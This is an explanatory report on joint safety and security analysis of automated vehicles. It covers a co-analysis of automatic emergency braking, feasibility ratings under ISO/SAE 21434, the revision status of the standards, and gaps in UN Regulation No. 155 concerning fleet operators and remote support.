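Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an obstacle and the driver does not react. A fault or an attacker could cause a crash by making the car brake too late, or brake hard on a motorway when the road is clear. In *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a single safety and security co-analysis to look for both causes in the AEB of an experimental vehicle. They took the list of components and connections from the vehicle but report no attacks on it, so the results are engineering judgements rather than measurements.

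### How the analysis merges HARA and TARA

The usual methods of fault analysis start from a component that fails and trace the consequences. Li and colleagues built on system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats a system as controllers that issue commands and asks which commands would be dangerous, even if no component has failed. STPA suits a joint analysis because a fault and an attack can lead to the same dangerous command. The procedure has five steps:

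1. Define one scope. The item definition that begins a HARA and the list of assets that begins a TARA become a single description of the system. The team named three losses to prevent (harm to people, damage to the vehicle and leaks of sensitive data), four hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance, and one threat, unauthorised remote access.
2. Draw the control loop, with the driver included as a controller, and map it onto the physical components. The second diagram shows the lidar, the cameras, the control units and the telematics unit that connects the car to outside networks, so it also shows where an attacker could enter.
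3. List the dangerous commands. A command can be missing, unneeded, badly timed or of the wrong duration. This gave six dangerous commands for the car's braking, four for the driver's braking and three for the maker's update server, such as an update that introduces a new weakness.
4. Trace what could cause each dangerous command, using a diagram that the team calls a loss scenario tree. This replaces the HARA's hazard analysis and the TARA's search for threat scenarios and attack paths.
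5. Rate the risk, add countermeasures and repeat the analysis until the risk is acceptable.

### What a loss scenario tree contains

A loss scenario tree has four layers. At the root is the dangerous command, which in the published example is a command to brake when the obstacle is still farther away than the safe distance. Below the root are the components that could cause the command, including the lidar and the brake control module.

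The third layer sorts the possible causes within each component into seven categories. Six come from STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Li and colleagues add a seventh, accidental failure, which covers random hardware failures and systematic faults. The bottom layer uses events joined by "and" and "or" to describe how each cause comes about.

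In the example, the lidar might fail, or an attacker might blind it with strong light or make it report an obstacle that does not exist. An attacker near the car might also enter through the telematics unit and send the brake control module a forged command. All these branches lead to the same root, so an engineer can see which countermeasures would block several of them.

### One risk matrix for two ratings

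Scenarios with purely accidental causes go through an ordinary HARA. For attacks, Li and colleagues combine three ratings. Controllability (0 to 3) comes from ISO 26262. Severity (0 to 3) is the worst of the TARA's four impact categories. Feasibility (1 to 5) comes from the five-factor points method, with the standard's "high" band split in two. The matrix has 80 cells, and every one of them follows a simple sum:

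risk level = controllability + severity + feasibility − 2

Negative results count as 0, and results above 7 become "7+". A second table then converts the risk level into both an ASIL and a security risk level:

| Unified risk level | ASIL | Security risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | QM | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | A | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | B | 3 |
| 6 | C | 4 |
| 7 | D | 5 |
| 7+ | beyond normally acceptable risk | beyond normally acceptable risk |

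For unneeded braking at motorway speed, the team rated severity 2 and controllability 3. They scored four attacks at between 14 and 18 points, which is medium feasibility, rated 3. The risk level is therefore 3 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 6, which gives ASIL C and security risk level 4.

The matrix uses feasibility where the HARA uses exposure. In a HARA, the same severity and controllability with the highest exposure class also give ASIL C. An attack of medium feasibility therefore counts as much as a driving situation that fills more than a tenth of a car's operating time. Rarity no longer lowers the rating, which matters because an attacker can wait for a rare situation. But Li and colleagues give no evidence for this equivalence, and they invite other teams to change the matrix.

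Controllability also changes the security rating. In the example matrix of ISO/SAE 21434, major impact and medium feasibility give a risk value of 3. The co-analysis raises this to 4 because a driver can hardly correct sudden braking at speed. In a driverless car, controllability would always be rated 3, so the risk value would again depend only on severity and feasibility.

The matrix has two weaknesses. Severity is the worst rating across four categories, so a serious breach of privacy can receive an ASIL, although ISO 26262 deals only with physical harm. Small differences in scoring can also change the result. In their published table, Li and colleagues give the false lidar obstacle 14 points, the lowest total that counts as medium. Two of those points are for expertise, but the expertise scale allows only 0, 3, 6 and 8. With 13 points, the risk level would be 7 and the braking function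 would need ASIL D.

### What separate analyses would miss

The clearest finding is that safety and security requirements conflict. The team used the tree to derive safety constraints, three of which limit delays in communication and computing. It also derived four security constraints: protecting the integrity of sensor data, encrypting and authenticating messages between vehicles, detecting intrusions, and authenticating every ECU. Pairing each delay limit with each security constraint gives twelve pairs, six of which conflict, and every security constraint conflicts with at least one delay limit. Separate safety and security teams could each have produced a correct list and discovered the conflicts only when they integrated the system.

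The lidar branch is also easy to miss. A HARA may omit it because a lidar that reports an obstacle when someone shines false signals at it has not malfunctioned. A TARA that concentrates on messages and software may omit it too, because the attacker never touches the car's network. The useful defences in the team's list are redundant sensors and better fusion of their data, both of which the team classes as safety measures.

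In a third scenario, the dashboard wrongly shows that the assistance system is working, the driver trusts it and does not notice an obstacle, and nobody brakes. The team traced this to a faulty display. An attacker who could alter the display might cause the same accident without sending a braking command.

These gains are plausible, but Li and colleagues did not measure them. They did not have separate HARA and TARA teams analyse the same car and then compare the results. They compared their method with others only in a table of features, where it identifies the widest range of causes and is among the most complex. A later paper, *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles*, adds SOTIF, the standard for systems that work as designed but misjudge a scene, to functional safety and cybersecurity.

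### What the two standards ask of each other

ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 require much less than a joint analysis. Clause 5.4.2.3 of ISO 26262-2:2018 requires a company to maintain effective communication between functional safety, cybersecurity and other relevant disciplines. Annex E of the same part gives guidance on how functional safety and cybersecurity might interact, but it is informative, so companies don't have to follow it (Bramberger, Martin and colleagues, 2019, *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems*).

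Clause 5.4.1 of ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement to identify related disciplines and set up communication with them. Clause 15.5 takes the safety impact rating from the severity classes in ISO 26262-3:2018, clause 6.4.3. Severity is therefore the only scale the two analyses share. Neither standard covers what to do when a safety requirement conflicts with a security requirement.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, propose eight points at which the teams should compare their documents, four during design and four during testing. The four design points, with clause numbers for ISO/SAE 21434 from its final draft, are these:

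| Design stage | ISO 26262 | ISO/SAE 21434 | What must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the function | Part 3, clause 5: item definition | 9.3: item definition | Users, surroundings and connected systems |
| Rating the risks | Part 3, clause 6: HARA report | 9.4: cybersecurity goals | Assumptions about exposure, likelihood and consequences |
| Functional concept | Part 3, clause 7: functional safety concept | 9.5: cybersecurity concept | Responses to failure, architecture and validation criteria |
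| Technical design | Part 4, clause 6: technical safety concept | 10.4.1: refined cybersecurity specification | The same points in technical detail |

Skoglund and colleagues consider eight points the minimum and acknowledge that they have not tested whether eight are enough. Bramberger and colleagues want the HARA and TARA teams to work more closely, running their analyses in parallel and considering each other's findings as they appear.

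### The next editions

Both standards are under revision, at very different stages. Drafts of ISO 26262 Parts 7, 8 and 9 went out for public comment on 14 October 2026, according to the British standards body BSI's status page, *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*. Part 9 contains the rules for dividing a safety requirement between redundant channels. On the same day, ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 10, the guidelines, whose scope is still hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would not appear before 2027, and the timing of the drafts is consistent with that.

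ISO/SAE 21434 is further behind, and the 2021 edition still applies. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the working group that writes the standard, expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. That would put publication in 2029 or later. The group has decided to keep the scope and structure, add guidance and examples, and leave external systems to other standards. The second edition will therefore not cover carmakers' online services, through which researchers have unlocked and started many cars.

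The group has meanwhile produced two supplements. The first, ISO/SAE TR 8477, gives guidance on testing cybersecurity, and BSI lists it as published on 25 November 2026. The second, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) and the new concept of targeted attack feasibility. In December 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) gave its expected publication date as the first quarter of 2026. The draft's entry at DIN, the German standards body, is dated July (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and BSI still listed the document as awaiting approval in late November.

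A CAL is the nearest thing in cybersecurity to an ASIL. It sets how thoroughly engineers must work on a cybersecurity goal, for example how many kinds of test they run. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 describes four levels. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) describes a draft with three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The level depends on the impact of an attack and on how the attacker gets in (over a network or with physical access, for instance), because these change less over time than the risk does.

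ISO 26262 requires an independent safety assessment for ASIL C and D, and for ASIL D the assessor must come from outside the department that did the work. Wooderson, of the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, suggests the same two degrees of independence for the second and third CAL in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (2026).

A CAL measures effort, not how well the result resists attack. Targeted attack feasibility partly addresses this by setting a target for resistance. In Lightman's example, a carmaker buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and tells the supplier that, once the protections are in place, attacks along one communication path must be no more than medium in feasibility. The supplier can work to that target without seeing the rest of the car's design. But targeted attack feasibility appears only in an informative annex, so a maker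 can conform to the document without setting any such target.

### Conflict one: a safe stop that an attacker can trigger

AEB in a car with a driver can be fail-safe, meaning that it switches itself off after an internal fault and the driver brakes as usual. In an ADS nobody takes over, so the system must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps enough function after a fault to bring the car to a safe stop. Skoglund and colleagues note that such a system relies more on outside communication and on sensors, which attackers could use to disable or deceive it. They conclude that its engineers must address safety and security together.

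Safety engineers want the car to stop if its driving computer no longer receives sensor data, so an attacker can stop the car by cutting off that data. This is easy on a CAN network, where any unit can keep the others on its segment from transmitting. Breier and Hou point out that this is a property of the protocol, which gives some messages priority over others, rather than a missing protection in one product. Authentication does not help because the attacker doesn't need to forge a message. The car's safety logic could then stop it in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

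Removing the automatic stop would be worse, because a car with a real fault would then keep driving without data. It would be better to give the backup its own sensors, power supply and network, so that it can still reach the hard shoulder if one segment is silenced. The two analyses should also cover the same case, so the HARA should rate the stop itself as a hazard in the worst place it could happen, and the TARA should list a forced stop as a damage scenario.

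Intrusion detection raises the same problem. Suppose a detector stops the car whenever it registers a possible attack, and it raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours of driving. Over a life of 8,000 hours, each car would make 0.8 needless stops on average. A fleet of 1.4 million cars, each driving an hour a day, would make 140 a day. Unless other evidence confirms the attack, an alarm should therefore trigger a milder response than an emergency stop, such as slowing down or switching to the backup.

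### Conflict two: authentication in a braking loop

Authentication lets a brake controller check that a command came from the right unit. The sender attaches a short code computed with a secret key, and the receiver recomputes it before acting. Both computations take time and the code takes up space in the message, so authentication conflicts with the limits on delay that Li and colleagues derived.

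The size of the cost depends on the delay, for which they give no figure. At 130 km/h a car travels about 3.6 cm in a millisecond. Suppose that AEB would have stopped the car just short of an obstacle, braking at 8 m/s², and that authentication adds 10 milliseconds. The car then begins braking 36 cm later and hits the obstacle at

√(2 × 8 m/s² × 0.36 m) ≈ 2.4 m/s,

or about 9 km/h. With a delay of one millisecond, it would hit at just under 3 km/h. These speeds are low compared with the harm from a forged braking command on a motorway, so a delay of this size would be worth accepting. The engineers still have to include it in a fixed time budget for the whole loop from sensor to brake, since several such checks in a row add up. Dedicated cryptographic hardware can shorten each of them.

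It is harder to decide what the controller should do when a check fails. Discarding the command stops forged commands, but it also blocks genuine ones whenever the two units hold different keys, perhaps because a workshop replaced one unit incorrectly. The security measure has then created a systematic fault, which the HARA should cover as a case of missing braking.

Authentication also does not protect against the false lidar obstacle, because it confirms only which unit sent a measurement. The lidar would send its false reading with a valid code.

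### Conflict three: two channels and one key

ASIL decomposition, defined in ISO 26262-9, lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two elements if each can meet the requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. They can then develop both to ASIL B, for example. This is attractive for automated driving because a complex driving computer is hard to develop to ASIL D, while a simpler channel that checks it is easier. Together, the two elements must still meet the ASIL D hardware failure target.

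If the two channels fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times below the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a cause that disables both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, equal to the limit. ISO 26262 therefore requires an analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers search for such shared causes.

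If both channels accept software signed with the same key, that key is a shared cause of this kind, and an analysis that looks only for faults may miss it. Anyone who steals the key can alter both channels, and the figure of 10⁻¹⁰ does not account for how likely that is. Using different suppliers and processors for the channels is a good defence against a design error, but it does not help if the carmaker updates both through one service.

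Breier and Hou's review of ten published hardware attacks on automotive components, from 2008 to 2025, suggests that such secrets leak. In eight, the researchers obtained a secret or software common to many units, or defeated a mechanism on which a unit's other protections depend, such as the check on its software at start-up. Seven attacks used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function to get in, and three recovered a key by attacking the cryptographic computation. Breier and Hou chose the studies deliberately, and all ten attacks succeeded, so the counts do not show how often attacks on cars would succeed. The studies do show that an attacker can buy a spare part and extract a shared secret from it without going near the victim's car.

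Redundancy inside a chip has a similar limit. Microcontrollers for ASIL D functions often run two processor cores in lockstep, performing the same computation on both and comparing the results to detect a random error in one core. Breier and Hou cite work showing that lockstep chips certified to ASIL D were still susceptible to faults induced by an attacker.

If each vehicle had its own keys, a stolen key would compromise only one car, but the two channels in that car could still share a key. Decomposition against attack therefore also needs separate keys for each channel and, ideally, separate authority to update them. A certifier could require the analysis of dependent failures to list every key, update route and service tool that the two channels share.

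### Feasibility as a substitute for probability

The co-analysis replaces the HARA's exposure rating with an attack feasibility rating, so the ASIL of a braking function is only as reliable as that rating. Breier and Hou tested ISO/SAE 21434's three example methods for rating feasibility on attacks that need physical access to a component.

The method based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general system for scoring software flaws, cannot distinguish a weak design from a strong one, and neither can the method that considers only how close the attacker must get. With CVSS weights, the exploitability score of a physical attack is at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. A component with an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as one with a well-protected key.

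The five-factor method can tell them apart, but it depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the attacker. Breier and Hou scored one attack, which disturbs a chip while it checks its software, under different assumptions. It received all four possible ratings. Feeding those ratings into Li and colleagues' matrix, with the severity and controllability they gave to unneeded braking, produces these results:

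| Assumed attacker | Points | Feasibility | Unified risk level | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to attack this kind of chip, unlimited access | 27 | Very low | 4 | B |
| Repeats a published attack, brief access to someone else's car | 21 | Low | 5 | B |
| Repeats it with a workshop's access | 15 | Medium | 6 | C |
| Repeats it on their own car or a spare unit | 11 | High | 7 | D |

The chip is the same in every row, but the ASIL ranges from B to D depending on what the analyst assumes about the attacker. That makes it a poor basis for certification.

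The braking study has the same problem. Of the 15 points for forging a command to the brake module, 7 are assigned because information about the telematics unit is not public. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou would count such information as public unless there is evidence that an attacker could not recover it from a spare unit. If that rule applied here, the total would fall to 8 and the risk level would rise from 6 to beyond the normally acceptable range.

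Engineers can add the failure rates of several causes, but they cannot add feasibility ratings. A threat takes the rating of its easiest attack path, so a car with one easy path gets the same rating as a car with twenty. Publishing an attack raises the rating of an unchanged car, and AI tools that reduce the time and skill an attack takes can do the same. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) argue that risk ratings should also reflect how likely the car's monitoring is to detect an attack, because attacks can receive the same risk value even when some are much harder to detect.

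Feasibility ratings remain useful for deciding what to fix first, and Breier and Hou propose rules to make them more consistent. Analysts should assume an attacker who repeats a known method, as smart card security evaluators already do when they rate the effort of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it. They should also not assume that a component resists attack without evidence that it does. The more an attack could achieve, the stronger this evidence has to be, ranging from a written argument, through a supplier's evaluation, to test results.

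Breier and Hou applied these rules to a hypothetical gateway whose open debugging port let an attacker read a secret shared by every car of the type. The method that considers only the type of access gave all seven physical attack paths a risk value of 1 or 2, so a company that acts on values of 3 and above would have left the port open. Under the new rules, five of the seven paths scored 4 or 5 and needed either a fix or a test. Breier and Hou have not yet checked whether different analysts reach the same ratings with their rules, or whether a real manufacturer would find the required tests excessive.

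## UN Regulation No. 155: approving a car's defences against attack

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. In those countries, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car until an authority has examined how the company manages the risk of attack and how it has protected that type. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes the regulation. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the text as amended to January 2025, covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit (ECU).

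The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing ones since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The agency adds that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434. A TARA done to the standard can therefore supply much of the evidence an approval authority needs, but that evidence has the same weaknesses as the TARA's feasibility ratings.

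### The certificate and the approval

An authority first certifies the manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS). The manufacturer describes its processes, signs a declaration and demonstrates that the processes work. These processes must cover finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current, and detecting and responding to attacks. They apply from development through production and until no vehicle of the type is still in use. The British agency's auditors read the company's documents and interview its staff.

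The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time whether the company still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not. If the certificate expires or is withdrawn, the authority may also withdraw the approvals of vehicle types that relied on it.

The manufacturer must also obtain approval for each vehicle type. For this, the regulation requires it to carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions and the vehicle's links to external systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat listed in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". It must then protect the vehicle with proportionate measures, including the relevant ones from Parts B and C of the annex, and test that they work.

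The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the documents for evidence of five things: control of risks from suppliers, the risk assessment with its test results, protective measures in the design, the ability to detect and respond to attacks, and logs that would let someone analyse an attack. It then tests a vehicle of the type, alone or together with the manufacturer, on a sample of the protective measures. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

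- did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, or left out risks related to the threats in Annex 5;
- did not protect the vehicle against the risks it had identified;
- did not secure any part of the vehicle set aside for aftermarket software or data;
- did not test its security measures sufficiently before approval;
- did not supply enough information for the authority to judge.

The authority tests whether the manufacturer has implemented the security measures it documented. Testing whether those measures are effective is mainly the manufacturer's job. The authority tests a sample, which must focus on risks that the assessment rated high, so it is less likely to test an attack path that an analyst has underrated. Breier and Hou could give one attack on one chip any of the four feasibility ratings by changing their assumptions about the attacker.

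### No limit on remaining risk

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the risk that remains after the manufacturer has protected the car. It defines risk assessment to include comparing a risk with criteria to decide whether it is "acceptable or tolerable", but does not supply the criteria. Measures must be "proportionate" and "appropriate", and the manufacturer must deal with new threats within a "reasonable timeframe". An engineer can compare a braking computer's hardware with the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but has no such figure for the computer's exposure to attack.

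In June 2019 the British co-chair of the drafting group explained that the group did not aim to specify technical solutions, list every risk or prevent every cyber event. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report on its page *Proposal for draft guidelines on cyber security and data protection* (2017). The report also records an objection from the European Commission's expert, who wanted pass/fail criteria, including for audits, because countries recognise one another's type approvals.

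Nobody can measure how often people will attack a car, so a limit in attacks per hour would be arbitrary. But without any limit, two authorities can reach different decisions about the same car and both comply with the regulation. A limit on attack feasibility would be more workable. One such rule might be that no remote path to the steering of a driverless car may be rated above "very low" for an attacker who repeats a published method. The draft ISO/SAE PAS 8475 already contains a similar idea, targeted attack feasibility, for contracts between carmakers and suppliers.

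Authorities that apply the regulation must employ staff with cyber security skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. A footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of the risk assessment knowledge required. GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026) summarises a recent amendment under which technical services that audit management systems must meet ISO/IEC 17021, the general standard for certification bodies. The amendment should make audits more consistent, but it does not define how secure a car has to be.

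### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers must continually monitor for threats, including threats to cars already sold. They must be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs, while respecting owners' and drivers' privacy. The vehicle itself needs measures to detect and prevent attacks and to preserve evidence of them.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can order it to fix any that do not, and may withdraw the certificate if the report or the response is inadequate. The regulation calls for more frequent reports "if relevant" but sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a single attack. UN Regulation No. 185 has separate reporting rules for driverless systems.

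It is less clear who is responsible once production ends. In 2019 the drafting group did not agree on how long manufacturers should support their vehicles, and its co-chair expected national rules to apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis of duties that continue after production, and on what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business. A driverless car needs someone to monitor it for attacks and update it for as long as it carries passengers because, unlike an ordinary car, it has no driver who could notice that something is wrong.

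### Annex 5 on sensors and trained models

Annex 5 lists 30 kinds of threat under seven headings, from attacks on manufacturers' servers to weaknesses left over from development. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that match many of them. They unlocked and started Kias and Subarus through unauthorised access to a server, one of the listed threats, and the annex's "superfluous internet ports left open" describes the weakness behind the Jeep recall.

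The annex also covers false information reaching the car, but its countermeasures fit these threats less well:

| Threat in Annex 5 | Countermeasure in Annex 5 |
|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite positioning signals | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Falsified driving data, such as speed or direction | Access control; comparing data from different sources |
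| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as a magnet held to a gearbox sensor | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Access controls would not stop someone from shining a light at a lidar, because that requires no access to the car. The most useful measure against this is comparing data from several sources, which resembles the use of redundant sensors that Li and colleagues recommended for automatic braking. The annex introduces this measure with "could", so it is a suggestion.

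Annex 5 does not mention cameras, lidar, road signs, machine learning or training data. Some attacks on a trained model still fall under the annex's general entries. A forged update that replaces the model counts as a compromised update procedure, and a supplier who hides a backdoor in the model has delivered software "engineered to enable an attack". But the annex has no clear entry for a genuine, correctly installed model that misreads an image prepared to mislead it. The nearest is "software bugs", but the usual remedy for a bug, finding and correcting the faulty lines, is not available for a trained model.

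Under Regulation No. 155, vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. A carmaker could retrain its driving model without changing any of these. It must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cyber security performance, but a retrained model that is easier to mislead counts only if that weakness is a matter of cyber security. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an additional management system for AI, covering training data, testing and changes to the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim of the proposal is to avoid re-approving every model update.

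### Is an altered road sign a cyber threat?

The regulation defines cyber security as the condition in which vehicles and their functions are protected from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components". Someone might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's perception software reads it as a speed limit. The manufacturer has to consider this attack only if it falls within that definition.

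A manufacturer could argue that Regulation No. 155 does not cover a road sign altered with stickers. The person who altered the sign never touched a component of the car or sent it a message. The camera recorded the scene accurately, and every circuit worked. The entries in Annex 5 mostly concern messages, software, access and hardware on the vehicle, and the co-chair said in 2019 that the drafters did not aim to secure systems outside the vehicle, giving a USB stick as an example. If stickers counted, so might a false lane marking or a person dressed as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and the manufacturer's assessment might have no clear limit. On this view, the sign belongs under SOTIF because the system misjudged the scene while working as designed.

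The argument for including the sign starts with the rest of the definition, which covers vehicles "and their functions". Reading signs is a function, and the attack works only because of a weakness in the camera and the computer behind it, which are electronic components. The regulation defines a threat as any "potential cause of an unwanted incident", and does not require the attacker to enter the car's network. Annex 5 also includes physical deception, such as holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor. The sensor still works and correctly measures the magnetic field around it. A false satellite signal likewise misleads a receiver that nobody has tampered with. Annex 5's list is open-ended, since the manufacturer must assess "any other relevant risk".

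The second reading fits the text better, mainly because of the magnet. If a false physical signal counts when it is applied to the car, there is little reason to exclude one placed beside the road. Regulators can address the manufacturer's worry about scope by limiting the assessment to alterations that exploit the software and so would not fool an attentive human driver. This limit would exclude a fake police officer, who would fool both the software and the driver.

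A manufacturer could still follow the narrower reading and obtain approval. The annex has no entry for the sign, so the authority would have to raise the issue itself and judge the manufacturer's response without a prescribed test. Even if the authority takes the wider view, the annex contains no fully suitable countermeasure, because a road sign carries no code that a car could use to authenticate it. The closest is probably comparing the sign with a map, which doesn't help with temporary signs at roadworks.

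### Which authority, and whose methods

Manufacturers often use several approval authorities. The regulation requires a valid CSMS certificate "relevant to the vehicle type" but does not state that the authority approving the vehicle must have issued it. In May 2026 France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that an authority must refuse approval if another authority issued the certificate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), their reasons were that one authority could then assess the company and the vehicle as a whole, and that it would be clear which authority the manufacturer reports to.

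Industry associations, including OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, opposed the rule. They pointed out that a management system covers a whole company, so a manufacturer using several authorities would need several certificates for the same system. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026) also records their concern that the legal consequences of a challenge to one of those certificates are unsettled. A comment paper from April notes that ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the general standards for quality and environmental management, impose no such condition. The associations wanted authorities to be able to accept one another's certificates by agreement, recorded in the approval documents.

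In August, the United Kingdom offered a partial solution in draft guidance that would let authorities cooperate and accept documents a manufacturer had already prepared for another authority. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's cyber security group discussed the dispute on 3 September without reaching consensus. Two weeks later GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, adopted an amended version of the proposal, which goes to a vote in March 2027. Accompanying guidance limits the rule to the manufacturer concerned, so a company that converts another maker's van may use a different authority.

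On safety, the regulators have the stronger argument. An approval relies on the company's monitoring and response for years after the sale, and an authority that never examined those processes has little basis for trusting them. But the regulators' approach also burdens industry. Under the rule as first proposed, a manufacturer working with four authorities would have the same processes certified four times, and again at least every three years.

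Each manufacturer deals with a single authority, but different authorities may still disagree, so the regulation has a procedure for resolving this. At least 14 days before first granting an approval under a given method, an authority must upload the method and criteria to DETA, a secure UN database. It must describe the "minimum performance levels" it has adopted for each requirement, which are the closest thing in the regulation to a pass mark. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authorities still disagree, the UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, which all of them then follow.

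This could gradually produce the common criteria that the Commission asked for in 2019, but each authority sets its own levels first, and the public cannot see them. By 2026, 23 authorities had uploaded about 153,300 approvals of all kinds to DETA, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An upgrade planned for early 2027 will adapt the database to guidance on Regulation No. 155. In May 2026 the cyber security group proposed revising the paragraph on how authorities notify one another of their methods. GlobalAutoRegs lists this proposal in a package that would also exempt equipment with negligible cyber risk, such as appliances that only draw power from the vehicle. In September GRVA adopted the clarification of the regulation's scope, which also goes to a vote in March 2027.

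How authorities share methods matters most for questions the regulation does not settle, such as whether to test with altered road signs. If one authority requires these tests and another doesn't, a manufacturer can apply to the second, and other countries will recognise the approval.

### Companies that run driverless fleets

In April 2026 the United Kingdom raised a gap in Regulation No. 155 that it had first described in September 2025. The gap concerns fleet operators. A company that runs driverless taxis may buy its cars from a manufacturer and have its own staff supervise them from workstations. The regulation obliges the manufacturer to manage risks from suppliers, but the operator is a customer. An attacker who breaks into the operator's computers could send the cars unauthorised requests, and the regulation does not define how to manage that risk, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN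 R155* (2026).

The existing text covers part of the problem. The risk assessment must consider interactions with external systems, and Annex 5 lists manipulation of functions that operate vehicle systems remotely. A careful manufacturer would therefore include the operator's workstation as an attack path, but the manufacturer cannot control the operator's passwords, staff or office network. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation No. 155, so an operator needs no certificate under it, even when its computers can stop hundreds of cars.

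The United Kingdom suggested that manufacturers identify the risks operators create, inform operators of them and specify minimum security controls for any workstation that connects to an ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed doing this by adding entries to Annex 5 on spoofed messages, injected code, unauthorised access and similar threats. In June the cyber security group concluded that the proposal needed further development. The group did not discuss it in September, but invited participants to consider a general refresh of Annex 5. The gap remains open as of early December 2026.

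Advising an operator on what controls it should have gives limited protection, because the operator can ignore the advice. A manufacturer could enforce some of those controls in the car, for instance by accepting requests only from registered workstations. An intruder who controls a registered workstation would still pass that check, just as attackers have sent valid commands through carmakers' own servers.

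### Four kinds of remote support

How much an intruder could do depends on what the workstation is allowed to do. The UN's rules on driverless systems have been vague about this. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only one, remote termination. The accompanying guidance is to explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to differ, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

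In October 2026 the United Kingdom sorted the terms into four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The first two columns below follow its definitions, and the third is an inference about what an attacker would gain.

| Category | What remote staff can do | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disable automated driving until someone lifts the order | Stop cars, possibly a whole fleet |
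| Remote fleet management | Observe the cars without driving them | Track cars and passengers, and pick a moment to attack |
| Remote assistance | Give the ADS information while it continues to drive | Mislead the ADS, for example by reporting that a blocked lane is clear |
| Remote driving | Perform the driving task from a distance | Steer, brake and accelerate |

Only remote driving gives an intruder direct control. The intruder needs no flaw in the car's own software, because the car is built to follow the remote driver's commands. With remote assistance, the ADS still decides how to move, so the danger depends on how much it relies on the information it receives. An ADS that checks a suggested route against its own sensors may reject one that leads into an obstacle, whereas an ADS that treats the suggestion as a correction to its perception might follow it.

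Remote termination gives an intruder the same power as the forced stop discussed for automatic braking, but from a distance and over many cars. A certifier may overlook this danger and treat termination only as a safety feature, because it ends with a stationary car. Suppose an operator runs 500 cars in one city and any workstation can terminate all of them. One stolen login could then stop all 500 at rush hour, some of them in tunnels or in front of fire stations, and they would not resume until someone lifted the order. Requiring two people to approve any order that covers more than a few cars would reduce the danger. It would also slow the response to a real emergency, such as a faulty update that is causing crashes, so the operator would need a quick way to reach the second person.

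An attacker can also block the connection to remote support, so that a car that needs help gets no response. The United Kingdom's paper raises the possibility of new requirements on how an ADS performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Such requirements would help with both safety and security, because a mobile network can also fail without an attack.

### Why a feasibility rating ages

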